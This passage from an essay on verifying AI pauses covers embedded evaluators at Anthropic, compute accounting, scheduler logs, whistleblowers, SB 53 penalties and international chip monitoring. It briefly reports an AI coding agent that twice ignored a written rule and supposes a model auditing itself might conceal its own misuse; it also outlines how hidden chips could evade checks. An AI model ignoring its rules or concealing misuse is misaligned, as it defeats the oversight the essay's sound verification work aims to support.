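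An evaluator with employee-like access can search the company's systems and may find a problem that staff did not think to mention or preferred not to disclose. In an ordinary document review, the reviewer mostly sees what the company hands over. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, METR worked with materials that included a draft of an internal review and written answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review can still have an effect. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines that its review anticipated.

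Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. He is probably right about a general audit of the company, but six people could do much more with a narrow question, such as whether a training run had started.

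The companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises concerns about independence. METR takes no payment from the companies but gets free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Zvi praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but says companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

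### Counting computing power

By measuring how a company uses its chips, an auditor can avoid many questions about what researchers intended. The AI Futures Project proposes that a frontier company use at least perhaps 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for work on capability. The group's forecasts assume that the published safety research would advance capability as much as putting another 5 percent of computing power into capability work.

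Suppose a developer has a million chips and wants to start a training run that would take 90 days on 200,000 of them. The two minimum shares leave only 50,000 chips for capability work, so the run would take at least 360 days. Raising the customer share to 100 percent would pause training, because the developer would have to leave idle any chip that isn't serving a customer. Staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

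To check the shares, an auditor needs to know how many chips the company controls, including rented ones. Suppliers' invoices help establish the number, but they don't record what the chips were doing, so the auditor also has to distinguish training from serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while serving a customer usually involves a much smaller group. Network taps, which measure traffic between chips, could detect this difference. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise because much of it consists of generating answers, as serving customers does. The auditor would have to confirm that the answers went to real customers and were not used as training data.

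Compute accounting is well suited to checking a pretraining pause but not a ban on research use, because small errors matter more for the ban. If the developer in the example hid 1 percent of its chips, those 10,000 chips would take almost five years to finish the pretraining run. In 14 days, though, they could supply 140,000 chip-days for other research, enough for many small experiments.

The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country. It also recommends developing technical proofs. For example, some chips have a sealed area that can sign a statement about which program it ran. A company would find the statement hard to fake without physically tampering with its hardware, which the group considers unlikely.

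### Logs, whistleblowers and penalties

Large computing clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns jobs to chips and can record who started each job, when, and on how many chips. These logs are the natural evidence for an audit, but the company controls them. If the company published a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every evening, auditors could detect later changes. For example, if someone deleted a job from the log for 3 March, the file would no longer match that day's fingerprint. Auditors could not use the fingerprint to detect a job that was never logged.

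Blocking forbidden use is better than recording it. Tech Trenches describes an AI coding agent that twice ignored a rule written in capital letters, and compares the 14-day rule to a file of such instructions. A developer could instead program its access system to refuse the new model to anyone without an approved exemption. An auditor would then start with a short list of exemptions rather than every request to the model.

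Employees may know about activity that was never logged. Suppose each person who knows about a breach has a 2 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then about 64 percent if 50 people know, and about 10 percent if five know. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they do not in practice, but it suggests that whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret pretraining run than a few researchers quietly using a forbidden model. Whistleblowers will also become less useful as AI agents do more of the work, because fewer people will know what is happening.

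California's SB 53 protects some of these employees from retaliation. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large frontier developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. An engineer who runs training jobs may not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

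Breaking a voluntary pause is often not illegal, which makes it harder for staff who report it to seek legal protection. SB 53 can help because it forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. If a company wrote its waiting period into its framework, falsely claiming to have followed it could break the law.

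The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic takes in that much in less than ten minutes. A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. If a breach is worth $200 million and auditors have a one in five chance of finding it, the penalty has to be more than $1 billion. The AI Futures Project thinks that if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing power, though it would still prefer to have auditors as well.

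### Auditing a 14-day waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day rule is the hardest of its commitments to check. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay mentions an evaluator who could judge what counts as safety work, but no log of which jobs used the new model. METR's right to report on Anthropic's practices should let it examine the rule.

Suppose a developer with the same rule finishes training a model at noon on Monday 1 March 2027. It may not use the model for capability research until noon on 15 March. An evaluator would need six sets of records:

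1. **The end of training.** The log of the last training job shows when the clock started. METR's published report is not precise enough for this, because it gives only the months in which Anthropic finished its unreleased models, as The Indian Express reports. The evaluator should also check earlier saved versions of the model. One from 26 February would be almost as capable, and researchers might use it without breaking the letter of the rule.
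2. **Copies.** The developer lists every place where it stored or ran the model, including any smaller models that it trained to imitate the new one.
3. **Permissions.** The access system shows who could use the model, for which exempt purpose, and who approved it.
4. **Sessions.** Each session record shows the user, the project, the time, the request and the answer.
5. **Chips.** If 2,000 chips ran the model and the recorded sessions account for the work of only 1,900, somebody has to explain the other 100.
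6. **The successor.** The evaluator looks at all code and data that staff added to the next model's project during the two weeks, and at which model produced them.

Nobody could read every session, so the evaluator would take a random sample. The table shows how many sessions the evaluator must read to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that breaks the rule, and how long the reading takes at five minutes per session.

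| Share of sessions that break the rule | Sessions to read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 |

Six people could read 3,000 sessions in about a week, but 30,000 would take them more than two months. If they recognised only half the violations they read, they would need to read twice as many sessions. Random sampling also gives a session containing a trivial question the same weight as one that redesigns a training method. The evaluator should therefore read all the longest sessions and all those that touched the successor's code, and sample the rest.

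AI reviewers could read far more records than human reviewers. The AI Futures Project notes that a company can shut them down and wipe their memories afterwards, which makes them suitable for reviewing confidential material. Relying on the new model itself for this would be unwise, since it might miss or conceal its own misuse.

Some sessions would remain hard to classify even with complete records:

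| Case | Why it might be allowed | Why it might be a breach | What could help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety team has the model write examples that teach its successor to refuse dangerous requests | The purpose is safety | The examples go into the successor's training | Whether they also improve the successor at other tasks |
| Staff run capability tests on the model, and researchers change their plans after seeing the scores | Safety staff need the scores | The scores guide capability research | A record of who saw the scores, and when |
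| An engineer uses the model to speed up the billing database, and a research team copies the code | The original task was not research | The code speeds up research | The history of the code |
| A researcher gets an idea from the model during security work and tests it with an older model | The older model ran the experiment | The new model supplied the idea | Probably only an interview |

The AI Futures Project believes auditors could learn to tell which uses count as AI research "with some iteration". They would learn faster if they published their rulings for later auditors and staff at other companies to follow.

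METR's current terms would leave two gaps in such an audit. Because METR cannot see customer data, it might not notice a customer who was really a contractor doing research for Anthropic. And because METR cannot see model architecture, Anthropic might withhold some of the sessions most likely to involve work on a successor. Anthropic could partly close the second gap by letting METR see who ran those sessions and for how long, but not their contents.

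Even a good audit could not prove that no one had used the model for capability research. The evaluator could report that the records were consistent with the number of chips, that the sample contained no clear violations, and that four named cases were disputed. If Anthropic published a statement like that after each waiting period, outsiders would know far more about the rule than they do now.

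### What outsiders know about Anthropic's November date

Outsiders may also be unable to verify the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see the run begin. If so, Anthropic's own documents are the only evidence of the planned and actual start dates.

One of those documents, the share offering filing that disclosed the delay in October, is stronger evidence than an essay. It came five weeks before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic did not make up the delay for the essay. Investors can also sue a company over a false statement in a prospectus, and for this reason Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. But the filing does not establish the original start date or rule out that other causes, such as a late delivery of chips, would have delayed the run anyway.

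Some outsiders may have seen the date. METR received forecasts for future models during its study, and from mid-October its six embedded employees could have looked at internal schedules. They might have seen the plan before Amodei announced the change. But neither METR nor Anthropic is known to have confirmed this publicly, so the public is no better informed.

Once the run has started, METR could settle much of this by reporting when Anthropic originally planned to begin, when it changed the plan and when it began. Anthropic would have little basis for redacting those dates under the agreed terms, because they are not customer data, legal advice or details of model architecture.

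METR and Anthropic would first have to agree on what counts as starting the training run. Smaller research runs have continued throughout the delay, and a developer could begin a large run on a few chips and add more later. The two might define the start as the first job that trains the new model on more than a set number of chips. Anthropic's restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models may make this easier to check, because an evaluator would have fewer places to look.

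### Verification between countries

Governments that agreed to a pause would have to check one another, and they could hide far more than a company can. A state can build secret data centres, tamper with equipment and punish whistleblowers severely. The AI Futures Project says the US government would find it harder to agree on auditors with China than to choose them alone. In September 2026 the White House announced steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would let the two governments exchange warnings but not inspect each other's computers.

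Much of the research on this problem builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed a system with three parts. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in their memory. Developers would keep records of their training runs so that they could show an inspector which run had produced a given snapshot. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

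Inspectors could check a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 10,000. A run that used more chips would be easier to detect. The calculation assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the country has registered all its chips.

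*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches that states could eventually combine. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Several approaches together would be harder to defeat than one, but the researchers warn that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to break them.

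| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Roughly how many chips a country has | Usable now, though smuggling leaves gaps |
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | In use, but cannot tell training from serving customers |
| Inspections | How many chips are on a site and how staff have connected them | Familiar from arms control, but both sides must agree |
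| Network taps | Whether chips are exchanging data as they would in a large training run | Need more development to withstand a state |
| Reporting by the chips themselves | What the chips have been running | Some parts exist, but not a complete system that rival states trust |

Outsiders could monitor power use, because large sites draw so much that they are hard to hide. If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips draw 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. A country could spread the chips over 50 sites of three megawatts each. Those sites would be much harder to find, but spreading out the chips would also make it harder to train one large model.

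Zvi reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. The version of that bill that US senators introduced in 2025 would have required exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming their location. This would help a government count chips in other countries, but it could not tell from location alone what a chip was doing.

The AI Futures Project calls chips outside the monitored system "dark compute". If a country hid 5 percent of two million chips, those 100,000 could be enough for a substantial secret training programme. The group recommends acting early to stop such stocks from building up, because a chip that nobody recorded at the factory is very hard to find later.

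The simplest pause, and the easiest to verify, would be for two countries to switch off most of their AI chips. Satellites and power meters could detect much of the change, and inspectors would not have to work out what each chip was running. But customers would lose the services those chips provided. The alternative is to modify data centres so that they can serve existing models but not train new ones, which the AI Futures Project calls "inference-only retrofitting". Customers could keep using AI during the pause, but engineers would have to design and test the equipment first.

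The group recommends that the US government and companies pilot verification methods now, even without enforcing any limit. It says that if the two countries reached an agreement before the methods were ready, each might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time.
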